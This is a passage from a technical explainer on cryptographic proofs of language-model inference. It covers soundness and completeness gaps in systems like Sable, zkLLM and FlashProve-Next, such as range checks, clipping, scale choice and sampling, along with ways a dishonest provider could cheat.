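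A single missing range check can break this guarantee. To normalize a row, Sable adds 1 to the sum of its squares and scales the result by a power of two so that it falls between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶. For a sum of 130,050, an honest prover divides by 4 and gets 32,512. But multiplying 130,050 by 2¹⁴ gives p + 32,767, which wraps around modulo p to 32,767 and also falls in that range. A dishonest prover could therefore claim the sum is about 2, making the normalized row about 255 times too large. Sable prevents this by allowing multiplication only for sums below 2¹⁶.

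During Sable's development, a randomized search found another gap, which allowed false results for an operation that can multiply, rather than divide, by a power of two. Solberg added the missing bound and a test that tries to prove the forged values. On real text, about 1.7% of the rows in the affected layers use this multiplication, so the operation can't be left out.

### When an honest prover can't prove its result

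The opposite requirement is completeness, meaning an honest prover can always convince the verifier. Hao and colleagues define it as success with probability 1. For zkLLM, Sun and colleagues prove that an honest prover fails only with negligible probability, but they assume that every value the prover looks up is in the table.

Suppose an exponential table covers gaps from 0 to 4,095 at a scale of 256. A score 20 below the maximum has a gap of 5,120, which isn't in the table. Its exponential would round to zero, but the prover can't prove that. The same problem can occur outside softmax. If a 16-bit format covers numbers up to 8 and an unusual prompt produces a value of 10, the format can't represent it.

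A circuit can clip such values, replacing anything beyond the limit with the limit. But it must check that clipping was necessary, or a dishonest prover could clip a gap that was within the limit and make the model ignore a token. In Sable, the prover marks each clipped 8-bit value with 1 or −1 and every other value with 0. The circuit then checks the rounding of values marked 0 and checks that each clipped value was beyond the limit before clipping.

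With clipping, the proof covers a function that can differ from the original model on extreme inputs. The choice of clipping limit matters, as Wang's clipping of low scores in NanoZK showed. In the table from 0 to 4,095, the last entry is zero at any output scale up to about 4 million, so clipping to that entry would do no harm.

Sable also scales each row separately, dividing it by the smallest power of two that makes every entry fit between −127 and 127. If the largest entry is 1,000, the divisor is 8 and the entry becomes 125. The circuit has to check that no smaller divisor would work. Otherwise a dishonest prover could divide by 64, which would turn 1,000 into 16 and every entry between −32 and 31 into 0.

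Some inputs still have no valid result in Sable. For example, its activation function accepts inputs only up to a fixed size, and the honest prover aborts if a value exceeds it. Solberg found that the first token of a prompt is a particular risk because it attends only to itself, which makes some tokens produce unusually large or small values. The conversion program therefore runs every token in the vocabulary as a first token and widens the ranges where necessary. For Qwen3-32B, accommodating a few rare tokens meant storing the main row of numbers with 8 fractional bits instead of 10, which reduced precision for every prompt.

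Failures also give a dishonest provider an excuse. If honest proofs failed for 1% of requests, a provider could answer that many with a cheaper model and blame an overflow. The customer can check whether the integer model really fails by running it, but only if the weights are open. Song adds that failures leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden intermediate values. Someone who sends enough prompts could, according to Song, exploit even a low failure rate. FlashProve-Next aims for at most one failure in about a million replies, even for prompts designed to cause failures.

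### Choosing the scales from the weights

zkAgent avoids such failures because, as described earlier, Wang and colleagues choose its scales from the weights and not from the input.

In a transformer, every intermediate result can be bounded before seeing any prompt, because normalization limits the size of each row. Without γ and β, a LayerNorm output with 768 entries has a length (the square root of the sum of its squares) of at most √768, or about 27.7. Multiplying that row by a weight column of length 2 gives a result between −55.4 and 55.4. The weights limit every query, key and value in the same way. Those limits bound the attention scores, and a weighted average of values can't exceed the largest value. Continuing through the model gives a limit for each later result.

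A scale that leaves room for the worst case reduces precision on typical inputs. A result reaches 55.4 only if the row points in exactly the same direction as the weight column. If the two are unrelated, the result is typically around 2, which is 28 times smaller, so nearly five bits go unused. Choosing the scale from sample texts, as Sable does for some of its constants, uses those bits but risks a failure on an unusual prompt. A prover with a large field can also use more bits, but this makes the range checks longer.

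### Proving the floating-point computation

Since 2025, several projects have tried to prove floating-point results instead of replacing them with integers. One is ZIP, the double-precision system from *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*. Its circuits for non-linear functions are up to 1,000 times smaller than those of earlier methods.

A check on relative error, like ZIP's, also accepts more than one result. For a division a/b, such a check could accept any c for which |b · c − a| is at most δ · |a|. Double precision keeps 53 significant binary digits, so if δ is 2⁻⁵⁰, roughly 8 to 16 neighboring numbers pass. This is still far stricter than the 1% in zkLLM. Language models usually run in formats with 16 bits or fewer, so a proof in double precision doesn't reproduce the server's exact numbers either.

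*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only random parts of the original computation. The prover commits to all intermediate values, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The guarantee is weaker because it relies on different models producing clearly different intermediate values. The attacks the researchers tried on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier failed to produce convincing false values, but a better attack might succeed.

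Song's FlashProve-Next also takes samples, but proves each one in zero knowledge. The server runs its normal floating-point software and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. For a sampled block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the expected rounding error for that operation. Because each check starts from the server's recorded values, errors from earlier blocks don't accumulate. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 3.8 million honestly computed blocks and rows.

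With the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in each category, or replace just under half of the tokens, and this proof will still pass. If half of the blocks are wrong, 105 random samples all miss them with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a provider is unlikely to succeed even in 2⁶⁴ tries. The system takes three such groups of samples, 315 in total. Lowering the share of wrong blocks that the samples are meant to catch from 50% to 10% requires 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

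Song reports 450 seconds to prove a reply from Qwen3-0.6B, using a less strict setting with 153 samples. The proof that this faster version is zero-knowledge isn't finished. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens for a model more than 50 times larger, but Sable isn't zero-knowledge and proves an integer model.

In FlashProve-Next, softmax also limits what the proof can detect. Any tolerance that accepts honest rounding also accepts a server that ignores tokens with very low attention weights, since both change the output by similar amounts. Song found that a server running Qwen3-4B could save 12–15% of the computation this way for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, if it knew in advance which tokens to ignore. These savings fell to 6–8% and 19–37% when the server also had to record the logarithm of each row's sum of exponentials, the quantity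 zkLLM uses as its shift.
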